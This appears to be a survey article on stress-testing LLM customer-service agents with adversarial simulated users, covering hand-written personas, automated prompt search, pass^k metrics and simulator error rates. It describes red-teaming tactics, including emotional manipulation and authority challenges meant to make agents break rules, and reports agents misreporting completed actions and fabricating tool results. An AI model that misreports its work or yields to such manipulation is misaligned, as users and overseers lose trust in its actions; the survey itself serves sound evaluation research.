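# Choosing adversarial users to test language models in dialogue

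## What a dialogue stress test measures

A dialogue stress test evaluates a language model by having it talk with a simulated user chosen to make it fail. The simulated user is usually a second language model, given an identity and goals to act out. Researchers have simulated the users of dialogue systems since the 2000s because live trials are slow and costly and expose real people to bad systems (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, *DIAL*, 2025). Choosing difficult users addresses a newer concern that language models trained as assistants tend to stay cooperative when they play customers. In *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) argue that scores earned against such customers overstate how well an agent would do with real ones.

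### The parts of a test

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around cases such as a shop's automated service agent handling a return. In one case, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's written policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she cannot do both. She prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear both figures (54.04 for the return, 41.64 for the exchange). The policy also requires the agent to verify her identity, by email or by name and zip code, and to get an explicit yes before changing anything. The refund must go to the original payment method or to a gift card she already holds.

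The target is the language model under test, here the service agent, which reads the policy and calls the shop's software tools. The user simulator is the model and prompt that play Mei. The prompt gives her identity, her wishes and her mood (in debt, sad, very brief). The simulator receives the conversation but not the agent's tool calls. The task consists of Mei's goal, the facts she knows and the starting contents of the shop's database. The environment is the database and the tools that read and change it.

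When the conversation ends, a judge scores the complete record, called a rollout. The τ-bench judge is a short program that gives a score of 1 if the final database matches the annotated outcome exactly (the bottle returned, the refund on the right card, nothing else changed) and the agent's messages contain both figures, and 0 otherwise. Its successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), adds other checks, such as whether the agent took particular actions or whether a plain-language statement about the conversation is true.

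A stress test counts only the failures its judge can detect, however difficult the user is. An agent that issues Mei's return without asking her to confirm has broken the policy, but it can still score 1 because it leaves the database in the right state, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge.

### Why the adversary is a policy

An attack that consists of a single prompt is a string of text, and anyone can copy it and try it on another model. A conversation does not allow this. Mei's second message depends on whether the agent asked for her email address or her order number, and a customer who read from a prepared script would soon be answering questions nobody had asked. What the tester really chooses is a rule for producing the next turn from everything that came before. In the notation of Zhu and colleagues,

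$$u_t \sim \pi(u_t \mid h_t, c)$$

where $u_t$ is the user's next turn, $h_t$ is the conversation so far, $c$ is the background the user brings to it and $\pi$ is the policy. (This is "policy" in the sense of reinforcement learning, and has nothing to do with the shop's written rules.) The tilde means that the simulator samples the turn, so one policy can produce a different conversation every time. A turn need not be a sentence, either. In the telecom tasks of Barres and colleagues the simulated customer can also switch airplane mode on and off on a mock phone.

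A written persona is a string that has no effect until a model acts on it. In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a persona $p$ to a simulator backbone $\mu$, the language model that writes the user's words. This induces the user policy $\mu(\cdot \mid p)$, so the same persona on a different backbone gives a different simulated user.

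Fixed scripts also become outdated and miss weaknesses that newer models still have. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran 73 published test cases that check whether a model retracts a correct answer when the user wrongly objects. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model newer than the test cases, passed every one. But a simulated user trained on the same cases, which could adapt its objections to the model's replies, made it back down about half the time.

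### Adapting during the conversation and fitting beforehand

An adversary can have two properties that are easy to confuse. It may adapt within a conversation, so its next turn depends on the target's last reply. It may also have been fitted to the target beforehand, meaning that its builders improved it using the target's behaviour in earlier conversations. The three kinds of adversary are classified below by these two properties, with a fixed script for comparison.

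| Adversary | Adapts to replies | Fitted to this target | What the fitting changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | No | Usually not | Nothing |
| Hand-written persona | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Searched adversary | Yes | Yes | The wording of the user's instructions |
| Trained adversarial policy | Yes | Yes | The weights of the model that plays the user |

A hand-written persona might describe Mei, a customer, as impatient and inclined to give her order number only on the second request. The simulator responds to each of the target's replies, so Mei adapts during a conversation. But the author wrote her description before testing began, and nothing carries over from one conversation to the next. A searched adversary can start from the same description, which a program then revises based on the target's performance, without changing any weights. For a trained adversarial policy, reinforcement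 learning updates the simulator's weights, rewarding turns that lead the target to fail. Search and training both use a query budget, which is the number of interactions with the target that the builders are allowed.

Huang and colleagues instead sort methods by their contact with the target, which can be prior knowledge only, offline interactions or online interactions. Their offline family includes both a model fine-tuned on logs of the target's answers and an off-the-shelf model that reads the target's earlier turns in the current conversation. That grouping suits a study of how many queries each method needs. For choosing an adversary, it is better to separate the two models, because only the fine-tuned one has information about the target before the conversation starts.

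Difficult-user instructions found by search are always fitted to a particular model. Sharma and colleagues searched for such instructions against two smaller models and then tried them on gpt-5.6-sol, where they had no measurable effect. Instructions searched against gpt-5.6-sol itself lowered its reliability a good deal. Some of the effect did carry over between the two smaller models, so transfer needs to be measured case by case.

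In this literature, "adversarial" can also describe how a user simulator is trained, which has little to do with making a target fail. The simulator learns to pass for human by fooling a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell simulated users from real ones. Zhu and colleagues built such a simulator for a mental health chatbot, and *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) uses a similar method.

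### Sincere, malicious and invalid users

A difficult customer may be honest. Mei can ramble, hold back her order number and change her mind about the chair while wanting only a return that the shop allows. A malicious customer wants an outcome that the policy forbids. Sharma and colleagues restrict their adversary to difficult users who are not trying to trick the agent into breaking its rules.

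Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACT-Bench*, construct matched pairs of malicious and sincere customers. In one scenario, a malicious customer tries to have a refund issued as a new gift card and sent to an outside email address without the required approval. The sincere counterpart asks for the refund on a gift card already attached to the account. The two requests sound much alike, but the agent should refuse the first and grant the second. Where a permitted alternative exists, the malicious customer eventually asks for it, and the agent fails if it does not then provide it, so it cannot pass these scenarios by refusing everything.

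A simulated customer can also accidentally make a task impossible. If the simulator invents an order number, or insists on a refund to an account that the task never mentioned, the agent cannot reach the annotated outcome whatever it does, and its score of 0 gives no information about the agent. A rollout is valid only if the user kept the assigned goal, gave the facts the agent needed and left the task solvable. Validity matters more in a stress test than in an ordinary evaluation, because a search that rewards low scores will also reward users who break the task.

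Published error rates for simulated users vary widely. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) separates harmless slips from "task-critical" errors, which could prevent even a correct agent from succeeding, and reports critical errors in 4 of 194 conversations. Barres and colleagues report critical error rates of 12% for the original retail simulator and 6% for their telecom one, where the mock phone constrains what the user can do. Xie and colleagues audited 872 conversations from τ-Trait, a benchmark that gives users traits such as impatience, and found critical errors in 244, or 28%. Different people counted the errors, so small differences between these rates mean little. But at a rate of 28%, simulator errors could easily explain an apparent weakness in the agent.

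Researchers set different limits on how an adversarial user may behave. Xie and colleagues require the user to preserve the goal, the facts and the constraints of the environment. Sharma and colleagues also require the user to sound natural, stay consistent, avoid excessive repetition and keep seeking the goal. A customer who types "just refund it" six times in a row might meet the first set of requirements but not the second.

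### Average score and worst score

Fix the target, and let $V_i$ be the judge's score, between 0 and 1, for a rollout $\xi$ on task $i$. Following Xie and colleagues, the expected score against a user policy $u$ counts valid rollouts only:

$$J_i(u) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,V_i(\xi) \mid \xi \text{ is valid}\,\right]$$

The average score over a population of users $D$, across $N$ tasks, is

$$\text{Average}(D) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{u \sim D}\left[J_i(u)\right]$$

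The average score measures how well the agent does, on average, with a customer drawn at random from the population and given a task. If the population resembles the shop's real customers, this score predicts how well the agent will do on an ordinary day.

A worst score needs an adversary class instead of a population. The class, written $\mathcal{U}$, is the set of users the test allows, fixed by their goals, knowledge, access, effort and the limits on their behaviour. Knowledge alone can change it. The malicious customer of Hashemi Rad and colleagues never sees the shop's policy, while CRAFT, an earlier attack framework they discuss, has a planner that analyses the policy directly. Two versions of the worst score are in use:

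$$\text{Worst}_{\text{one}}(\mathcal{U}) = \min_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i(u) \qquad\quad \text{Worst}_{\text{each}}(\mathcal{U}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{u \in \mathcal{U}} J_i(u)$$

The left-hand version uses the single customer who does the most damage across all the tasks, which is the kind of persona Xie and colleagues search for. The right-hand version allows a different worst customer for each task, which is closer to what Sharma and colleagues do. Suppose the agent succeeds with a terse customer in 90% of returns and 30% of exchanges, and with an indecisive one in 50% of returns and 80% of exchanges. With equal numbers of both customers and both tasks, the average score is 0.625. The worst single customer is the terse one, at 0.60. Choosing the worst customer separately for each task gives 0.40. The agent is the same in all three cases, so two papers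 that both report "worst-case" results may not be comparable.

No search tries every user in the class, so, sampling noise aside, the lowest score it finds is an upper limit on the true worst score, and a longer search might find a lower one. Counting only valid rollouts creates another problem, because a persona could make most of its conversations invalid and still look like a strong adversary in the few that remain. Xie and colleagues therefore also set a minimum share of valid rollouts in their formal definition. A worst score applies to the class of users that the testers searched, and by itself it doesn't estimate how often real customers behave that way.

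### Repeated trials: pass@k and pass^k

Because the simulator samples its turns, the agent may succeed with Mei on Monday and fail with the same Mei on Tuesday. Testers therefore run each task several times and summarise the results in one of two ways. The measure pass@k, which comes from code generation, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can run unit tests and keep the attempt that works. A customer gets one conversation, and for that setting Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed. If a task has $n$ trials and $c$ of them succeed, the estimates are

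$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k} \qquad\qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over tasks. Both formulas take every possible group of $k$ runs out of the $n$ observed, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains for pass@k, and count the groups that qualify.

If the agent handles Mei's return correctly in 4 of 5 trials and $k = 4$, there are five ways to choose four of the trials. All five groups contain at least one success, so pass@4 is 1. Only the group that leaves out the failed trial consists entirely of successes, so pass^4 is 1/5, or 0.2. The plain mean is 0.8. The three measures differ in the same way in real results. On the τ-bench retail tasks with an ordinary simulated customer, Sharma and colleagues measured gemini-3.8-flash at a mean of 0.588, a pass@4 of 0.788 and a pass^4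 of 0.320.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calls pass^k a pessimistic bound on a model's capabilities, but pass^k differs from the worst score defined above. It measures whether the agent succeeds in all k runs with the same user policy, whereas the worst score is the lowest across different users. An agent could have a high pass^4 with a polite Mei and a very low one with a terse Mei.

Some papers use the name pass^k for a different measure. Xie and colleagues run three trials and define pass^k as the share of tasks with at least $k$ successes. Their pass^1 is therefore the share of tasks solved at least once, which is 94.4% for GPT-5.4 on telecom tasks with the default user. Under the original definition, pass^1 equals the mean score, which is 81.5% in the same setting. With three trials, the two definitions agree only at $k = 3$.

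A smaller discrepancy comes from how pass^k is estimated. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for agents in business workflows, defines pass^k as the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed but estimates it as $(c/n)^k$. For Mei's return that gives $0.8^4$, about 0.41, where the formula above gives 0.2. Neither estimate is reliable for a single task with five trials, but averaged over many such tasks, the paper's estimate is too high. If an agent's true success rate is 0.8 on each task, its true pass^4 is 0.41. The formula above averages 0.41, while the paper's estimate averages 0.52. The gap narrows with more trials, and the paper ran 20 per task.

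## Hand-written difficult users

Whoever writes a difficult user by hand decides, before any target model has answered, what will make that user hard to serve. The difficulty may be a trait, such as impatience, or a tactic, such as claiming an authority the user does not have. *AgentWorld* (2026) describes a framework for testing agents on users with different personalities. The framework gives each user a score between 0 and 1 on five personality traits, plus optional ones such as patience, and turns the scores into a persona. A user who scores 0.1 on agreeableness and 0.9 on neuroticism is confrontational and complains a lot.

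### Writing a persona and running it

For Mei Davis, the τ-bench customer with the water bottle to return, an impatient persona might read:

> You are busy and irritated. Write one short sentence at a time. The first time the agent asks for an order number, ask why it needs one; give the number when it asks again. If the agent lists several options, complain that this is taking too long, then choose the one that fits your task. These rules change only how you talk, so keep what you want and what you know exactly as your task describes them.

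The text includes no specific customer, order or amount, so a tester can use it with any task in the shop. Its last two sentences separate how the user communicates from what the user wants. Xie and colleagues make the same distinction in their simulator's prompt, where the persona affects "HOW you communicate, NOT WHAT you want or need".

The tester pastes the persona under Mei's goal and facts, then runs each task several times with it and several times without it. The difference between the two scores estimates how much her manner lowers the agent's score. To test another agent, the tester changes only the agent.

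Other details of the user can distort the comparison if they vary along with the trait. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) gave simulated users high or low extraversion and high or low agreeableness, and kept their name, occupation and gender constant. The language model that plays the user also needs to stay constant. *Lost in Simulation*, by Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, found that success rates on τ-bench retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. A tester who changed that model between agents could mistake its effect for a difference between the agents.

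### Keeping the user difficult

A model told to play an impatient customer often drifts back to politeness. In *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), people compared the first four and last four user turns of ten-turn conversations. When a written prompt set the trait, it faded in 94.3% of them. When the prompt asked for both impatience and incoherence, annotators recognised the impatience every time but the incoherence in only 2.5% of cases.

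He and colleagues, who built τ-Trait, set the trait inside the model that plays the user instead. They take pairs of replies to the same prompt that differ only in how strongly they show the trait, run the model on both, and record its activations (the numbers it computes internally), averaged over each conversation. The difference, averaged over $n$ pairs, gives a direction for the trait:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\right), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

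Here $a_i^{+}$ and $a_i^{-}$ are the averaged activations for the strong and weak replies. While the model writes Mei's next message, the software adds $\alpha v$ to its activations $h$, and a larger $\alpha$ makes her more impatient. Four pairs of replies were enough, and the model's weights don't change. The vector contains no information about the target, so this user is fixed in the same sense as a written persona, but people can't read the vector as they can a paragraph.

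With steering, the trait grew stronger in 52.4% of conversations and held steady in 24.8%. But this is not a like-for-like comparison with written prompts, because GPT-4.1 played the prompted users and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B played the steered ones. When He and colleagues repeated the test with another small model, Qwen3-8B, the steered traits faded in 62.6% of conversations.

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, kept the written prompt and surrounded it with further model calls that produce the difficult behaviour on cue. They drew four behaviours from marketing research and logs of real chats:

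- *Unavailable services.* A model reads the customer's goal and adds three requests that the agent's tools cannot fulfil. Mei might want a courier to collect the bottle this evening.
- *Tangents.* A model writes a remark that has nothing to do with the task and merges it into the customer's message. If the agent ignores the remark, the customer complains.
- *Impatience.* The customer may lose her temper when the agent reports a failure, or when she has supplied every fact and still has no result. The chance rises with each such event, and after the first outburst she stays cynical.
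- *Incomplete utterances.* The simulator shortens messages to a few words ("Book train, 2") or cuts them off partway through.

A tracker records which facts the customer has given. It marks anything lost in a cut-off message as unsent and stops her from leaving before she has said everything the task requires. After the conversation, another model checks that she communicated all of her requests and facts, and the researchers rerun any conversation that fails.

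Shim and colleagues compared their full simulator with one that only had descriptions of the behaviours in its prompt. Each simulated customer combined two behaviours. Among customers who were impatient and sent incomplete messages, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded with 92.4% of the prompt-only customers and 80.1% of the full simulator's on MultiWOZ, a set of booking tasks. The full simulator was harder in five of the six combinations. Nine annotators judged its behaviour more realistic in about 70% of comparisons.

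### How far the scores fall

Shim and colleagues tested five agents on 89 MultiWOZ tasks and 157 τ-bench tasks, with four trials of each. Averaging their results over the five agents gives these success rates:

| Customer | MultiWOZ (%) | τ-bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 61.0 | 29.7 |
| Unavailable services | 54.1 | 26.7 |
| Tangents | 46.6 | 22.7 |
| Impatience | 55.1 | 26.8 |
| Incomplete utterances | 49.5 | 27.8 |

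The averages hide large differences between agents. GPT-4.1-mini, the strongest of the five, barely changed with impatient τ-bench customers, going from 45.5% to 45.1%. GPT-4.1-nano, the weakest, fell from 23.6% to 9.8% on MultiWOZ when users went off on tangents. Part of that drop came from a limit of 30 reasoning steps per conversation. GPT-4.1-nano tended to ignore the tangents, which made users complain, and it often ran out of steps while dealing with the complaints.

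The failures also depended on the setting. When customers sent fragments in MultiWOZ, where agents have to look up how their tools work, the agents invented parameters that the tools do not accept. They almost never did so on τ-bench, which puts the full documentation in the agent's prompt. When customers asked for something unavailable, some agents repeatedly fetched the same MultiWOZ documentation, while Qwen3-235B, a large open model, made up results for tool calls it had never run. With impatient customers, all five agents apologised far more. Shim and colleagues think the apologies used up steps, since the agents that apologised most were those whose performance fell most, but with five agents this is only a plausible guess.

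Newer models may have different weak points. Xie and colleagues ran the same four behaviours against GPT-5.4 on 50 airline tasks. Emotional customers (the impatient ones above) lowered its score by 9.0 points, while tangents, the most damaging behaviour in the original study, lowered it by 2.0. Neither figure is precise. When another persona lowered GPT-5.4's score by 10.0 points on the same tasks, the 95% interval ran from a gain of 7.2 points to a loss of 27.8.

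He et al. tested four agents with skeptical, confused, impatient and incoherent customers, running each task three times. On retail tasks, performance fell by an average across the four traits of 39.6% for GPT-5, 30.0% for Kimi K2, 28.1% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GLM-4.5. The abstract reports average drops of 4% to 20%, which understates the GPT-5 results. No trait was the most harmful in every case. Impatience lowered GPT-5's performance by 62.6% on retail tasks but only 11.5% on telecom and telehealth tasks, where confusion did more harm.

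### Sharing personas among tasks

Both of these studies gave the same tasks to every kind of customer, whereas *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) gave each task a single persona. Its 315 tasks cover banking, airlines and retail, and in many of them the customer changes goal partway through, for example from unlocking a card to disputing a charge. The scores below combine correct tool actions (45%), compliance with expected behaviour (30%) and information passed to the customer (25%).

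| Persona | Customer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| EASY_1 | Polite, wants to go step by step | 0.533 |
| EASY_2 | Casual, distracted, confused | 0.475 |
| MEDIUM_1 | Businesslike and impatient | 0.554 |
| MEDIUM_2 | Curious, asks for explanations | 0.580 |
| HARD_1 | Suspicious, demands proof | 0.430 |

Rana and colleagues deliberately divided the tasks unevenly among the personas. MEDIUM_1 got a larger share because, they argue, experienced customers in a hurry make up most of the people who contact support. This is sensible for an average meant to resemble ordinary business, but it makes the personas hard to compare, since HARD_1 may have the lowest score because it happened to get harder tasks. The labels are also a poor guide to difficulty, since both MEDIUM personas scored above both EASY ones. The figures for how often agents recovered after a change of goal are even less usable, because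 the paper's table gives 0.585 for HARD_1 and its text gives 0.793.

### One tactic against six

Testers can also script a hostile user. *Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation* (Shouqi, Nazly and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B in three roles: a healthcare assistant that must not diagnose, a customer support agent that must not share personal data, and a financial advisor that must not guarantee returns. A second copy of the model, the interrogator, had ten turns to make the first break its role or its rules. In the baseline condition, the interrogator used only role drift, trying to talk the target out of its role. In the other condition, it could also use ethical probing, contradiction, confusion, challenges to authority and emotional manipulation.

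The overall score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. It fell from 0.837 to 0.634 for the healthcare assistant, from 0.867 to 0.693 for customer support and from 0.850 to 0.661 for the financial advisor.

This is a very small study, with only nine conversations per condition if each of the three roles was run once per random seed, of which there were three. The healthcare score under six tactics had a standard deviation of 0.038 across seeds, so a fall of 0.2 is unlikely to be due to chance. So for this model, the mixture was harder to withstand than role drift alone.

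Variety may not have caused the fall. The framework classes role drift among its easier tactics, and the other condition added the two that did most damage, authority challenges and emotional manipulation. Ten turns of emotional manipulation alone might have lowered the scores just as far. Testing each tactic separately would have settled this. Most breakdowns came in the second half of the conversation, but the interrogator favours the easier tactics for the first three turns, so the design also cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of tactic.

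The scoring adds some doubt because it relies partly on matching phrases. In the healthcare role, "you have" counts as a sign of diagnosis, which could also catch a harmless "if you have any questions". The measure is still useful, since three human experts rated how well the target kept its role in 60 turns, and their ratings correlated with the automatic ones at 0.82. Shouqi and colleagues also ran the six-tactic healthcare test on GPT-4o-mini (0.681) and Claude 3.5 Haiku (0.712), but they report no single-tactic baseline for either model, so we can't tell how much the extra tactics lowered performance.

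Shim and colleagues provide a better test of combined pressure because they tested each behaviour separately as well as together. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded on 45.1% of τ-bench tasks with impatient customers, 39.5% with customers who went off topic and 33.8% with impatient customers who also went off topic. Impatience did no harm by itself, but it lowered success by almost 6 points when the customer also went off topic.

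### The case for keeping a persona fixed

With a written persona, the tester knows what kind of pressure the model faced and can report a failure the developer can act on, such as "The agent fails when customers ask for things it cannot do." Shim and colleagues found and reduced this failure in a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. After training only on conversations with cooperative customers, the model succeeded with 91.6% of cooperative customers and 61.2% of those who asked for unavailable services. Adding conversations with difficult customers to the training data raised the second figure to 85.7%. This result is also a reason for caution about published personas. The training and test customers showed the same four behaviours, so the gain is weak evidence of how the model would handle a fifth.

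A fixed persona also follows the same instructions with every agent, whereas an adversary fitted to one agent may be much weaker against another. But the same instructions can still put more pressure on some agents than on others. In Shim and colleagues' simulator, an agent that reports failures makes its customers angrier, and one that ignores small talk gets complaints, so weaker agents face harder conversations. Real customers may well behave this way, but a tester comparing two agents should report how often each one provoked outbursts.

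A fixed, hand-written persona needs conversations only for the final test, because there is no search to run first. Xie and colleagues' search against an agent on one set of coding tasks took 690 conversations, and the final test took another 300.

Another team can repeat the test if it has the exact persona text and the same simulator backbone, but not from a label alone. Rana and colleagues' summary describes EASY_2 as easily distracted and confused, while the full persona text in their appendix describes a warm, detail-oriented parent booking travel for a family. A team that wrote its own EASY_2 from the summary would be simulating a different customer.

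### Behaviours the author did not think of

Authors can only include the difficulties they think of. Shim and colleagues reduced research on awkward customers to four behaviours, and He and colleagues chose four traits after analysing real support conversations. Rana and colleagues concede that their personas are "relatively benign" and leave out deceptive and hostile customers.

Xie and colleagues make the objection more specific, arguing that a list drawn up in advance may miss a particular agent's weakness. Their own search, which lowered scores more than Shim and colleagues' four behaviours did, found customers who don't notice when the agent makes a mistaken assumption and so don't correct it. Such a customer could be polite and coherent, and neither published list includes one.

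### When the persona breaks the task

A difficult persona can also make the simulated customer play the part wrongly. He and colleagues print two abridged conversations in which Omar Davis, an airline customer short of money, wants all his business-class flights changed to economy. With the default user, the agent finds five reservations and starts downgrading them. With the skeptical user, Omar resists giving his details. The agent eventually submits a change to one reservation with the cabin still set to business, and tells him it is now economy. Omar then ends the conversation. The agent made a mistake, but a customer who still wanted all his flights changed would have asked about the other four.

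Xie and colleagues audited 872 τ-Trait conversations and found task-critical errors in 28% of them, with rates from 25.2% for confused customers to 31.2% for skeptical ones. The customer contradicted a requirement of the task in 156 conversations, broke the form of the conversation in 94 (for example, by speaking for the agent or reciting the simulator's instructions), and asserted facts with no basis in the task in 27. Some conversations had more than one kind of error.

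These errors look like failures of the agent in the final score. Suppose an impatient Mei snaps, "Forget the exchange, I don't care what it would save me, just refund the bottle." In her task, though, she wants to hear both figures. The agent correctly refunds the bottle, as she asked. The judge finds only one of the two figures in the agent's messages and gives a score of 0.

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of valid conversations, whatever the customer's mood, and always fails when the simulator breaks the task. If the default customer never breaks the task, the agent scores 80%. If the impatient customer breaks it in 28% of conversations, the agent scores 0.72 × 80%, or 57.6%. The tester reports that impatience costs 22.4 points, when it has no effect on the agent at all. In general,

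$$\text{false loss} = s\,(e_{\text{trait}} - e_{\text{default}})$$

where $s$ is the success rate in valid conversations and the two $e$ terms are the simulator's error rates. If the default customer also breaks the task 12% of the time, the rate that Barres and colleagues found for the original τ-bench retail simulator, the false loss shrinks to 12.8 points.

Assuming the agent fails every broken conversation is too harsh, because the 28% covers all the audited conversations, including any in which the agent succeeded anyway. If the default customer made no errors and the agent in the example still succeeded in 40% of the broken conversations, its score would be 68.8% and the false loss 11.2 points. The audit also has no neutral customer for comparison, so it cannot separate errors caused by the traits from those caused by the small model that plays the user.

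Shim and colleagues' reruns protect against only part of the problem. Their check makes sure that the customer has delivered every fact and request, but the customer can still contradict one of them later. The results of He and colleagues need a correction for simulator errors before anyone reads them as measurements of the agents. If the 28% rate held for each agent and domain, simulator errors alone could account for GPT-4o's average loss of 12.8% on telecom and telehealth tasks, but not for all of GPT-5's 39.6% loss on retail.

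## Difficult users found by automated search

Two papers from October 2026 use automated search, instead of an author's judgement, to write the simulated customer's instructions. StressSim, by Sharma and colleagues, finds separate instructions for each task. TIPER, by Xie and colleagues, finds one persona for a whole domain, such as telecom support, and then tests it on tasks not used in the search. Both teams also tested the four hand-written behaviours of Shim and colleagues, so their results can help show whether automated search finds more than careful authors did.

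### Where the search loop comes from

Both methods adapt the prompt-improvement technique that *GEPA* (2025) introduced. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes its steps, which repeat in a loop. A program keeps a pool of candidate prompts, picks one as a parent, and runs the system with it on a small batch of tasks. A reflection model reads the full records of those runs, with feedback on each task, and writes a revised prompt. If the revision scores better than the parent on the same batch, the program scores it on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool.

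GEPA compares prompts task by task. A prompt that scores best on a few tasks can stay in the pool even if its average is poor. The more tasks it scores best on, the more often the program picks it as a parent. This makes the search less likely to settle early on variations of one idea.

In a stress test, the reflection model tries to lower the target's score instead of raising it. As *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* points out, the loop still assumes that gains on the tasks used for selection will carry over to new ones. TIPER checks this on held-out tasks. StressSim doesn't need the assumption because it searches and tests on the same task, but its results apply only to the tasks it searched.

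### How StressSim searches

StressSim splits the simulated customer into three parts, all run on gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. A goal tracker divides the customer's goal into sub-goals and marks each one as not attempted, in progress, completed, failed or affected by a user error. A planner uses the conversation, the tracker's list and a set of instructions to choose the customer's next action: what to reveal or ask, in what tone, whether to make a mistake and whether to leave. An utterance generator turns the plan into a message without access to the conversation. The search changes only the planner's instructions.

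A conversation is valid if it passes two checks, both made by judge models. First, the customer must state or confirm every fact the agent needs before the agent supplies it. Second, her behaviour must meet the requirements described earlier, such as sounding natural and keeping to her goal, and she must let the task progress. Write $C(\xi)$ for the result on rollout $\xi$, 1 if valid and 0 if not. If the task has $m$ sub-tasks and $S_j(\xi)$ is 1 when the agent completes the $j$-th, the adversary's score is

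$$R(\xi) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S_j(\xi) - \beta\,\bigl(1 - C(\xi)\bigr)$$

For each task, the search looks for the planner instructions with the highest expected $R$. Sharma and colleagues set $\beta$ to 5. If the agent completes one of two sub-tasks in a valid conversation, the adversary scores −0.5. If the agent completes neither but the conversation is invalid, the adversary scores −5. Scoring each sub-task separately lets the search identify instructions that make the agent fail part of a task, even before any have made it fail completely.

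The program begins with a seed prompt and some variants of it, and runs one conversation with each. It picks the highest-scoring valid candidates as parents. A reflection model then reads each parent's score, failed sub-goals, any validity breaches, and extracts from the dialogue, and writes new versions. The program runs one conversation with each new version, keeps the best candidates from both old and new, and repeats. After four rounds and 20 conversations in all, it returns the highest-scoring prompt.

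One conversation is a noisy test of a candidate. With the standard customer, gemini-3.8-flash fails about 41% of τ-bench retail conversations, so instructions that make no difference would look successful about 41% of the time.

In another of her τ-bench tasks, Mei Davis asks to return an office chair that arrived broken, then decides to exchange it instead. StressSim found instructions for the planner to start with few details, announce the change of mind plainly and ask the agent to recap what it is about to submit. The agent, played by gpt-5.4-nano, listed the replacements, and Mei chose a black leather chair and gave its item number twice. The agent told her it had submitted the exchange, but in its tool call it had entered her original chair as the replacement.

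The agent failed here, but the customer was not entirely convincing. One of Mei's messages opens with "Okay--chef's knife ready", which is unrelated to the rest of the conversation. This may be a side effect of writing each message without seeing the ones before it.

### StressSim against the hand-written users

Sharma and colleagues tested three targets on 50 tasks from each of three sets, with five valid conversations per task. They report that StressSim lowers task completion by 70% on average. This matches the average relative fall in pass^4, the chance that four attempts all succeed. Pass^4 falls by 69% over the eight combinations of target and task set where the standard score is above zero. The mean score, which occasional failures affect much less, falls by 22% over the same eight.

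The table below compares StressSim with whichever of the four hand-written users gave the lowest score, chosen separately for each measure.

| Tasks | Target | pass^4, standard | pass^4, hand-written | pass^4, StressSim | Mean, standard | Mean, hand-written | Mean, StressSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ | gpt-5.4-nano | 0.532 | 0.044 | 0.168 | 0.800 | 0.416 | 0.636 |
| MultiWOZ | kimi-k2.6 | 0.820 | 0.208 | 0.384 | 0.924 | 0.604 | 0.784 |
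| MultiWOZ | gemini-3.8-flash | 0.916 | 0.160 | 0.620 | 0.940 | 0.652 | 0.856 |
| Retail | gpt-5.4-nano | 0.076 | 0.044 | 0.000 | 0.268 | 0.176 | 0.240 |
| Retail | kimi-k2.6 | 0.320 | 0.168 | 0.000 | 0.552 | 0.412 | 0.272 |
| Retail | gemini-3.8-flash | 0.320 | 0.144 | 0.100 | 0.588 | 0.544 | 0.384 |
| Airline | gpt-5.4-nano | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.096 | 0.024 | 0.104 |
| Airline | kimi-k2.6 | 0.200 | 0.148 | 0.072 | 0.408 | 0.336 | 0.348 |
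| Airline | gemini-3.8-flash | 0.244 | 0.156 | 0.076 | 0.380 | 0.372 | 0.288 |

On pass^4, StressSim does more damage than every hand-written user in five of the nine rows. On the mean, it does so in three.

For gemini-3.8-flash in retail, StressSim's advantage over the hand-written users depends heavily on the measure. The hand-written customer who sends incomplete messages lowers pass^4 from 0.320 to 0.144, and StressSim lowers it to 0.100. The hand-written customer therefore produces 80% of the drop that StressSim does, without any search. The remaining difference of 0.044 is about what would result if three of the 50 tasks went from five successes to four, and Sharma and colleagues give no confidence intervals. But the same customer barely changes the mean, which falls from 0.588 to 0.572. The hand-written user who lowers the mean most, by asking for unavailable services, brings it only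 to 0.544, while StressSim brings it to 0.384. That gap is 40 conversations out of 250, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

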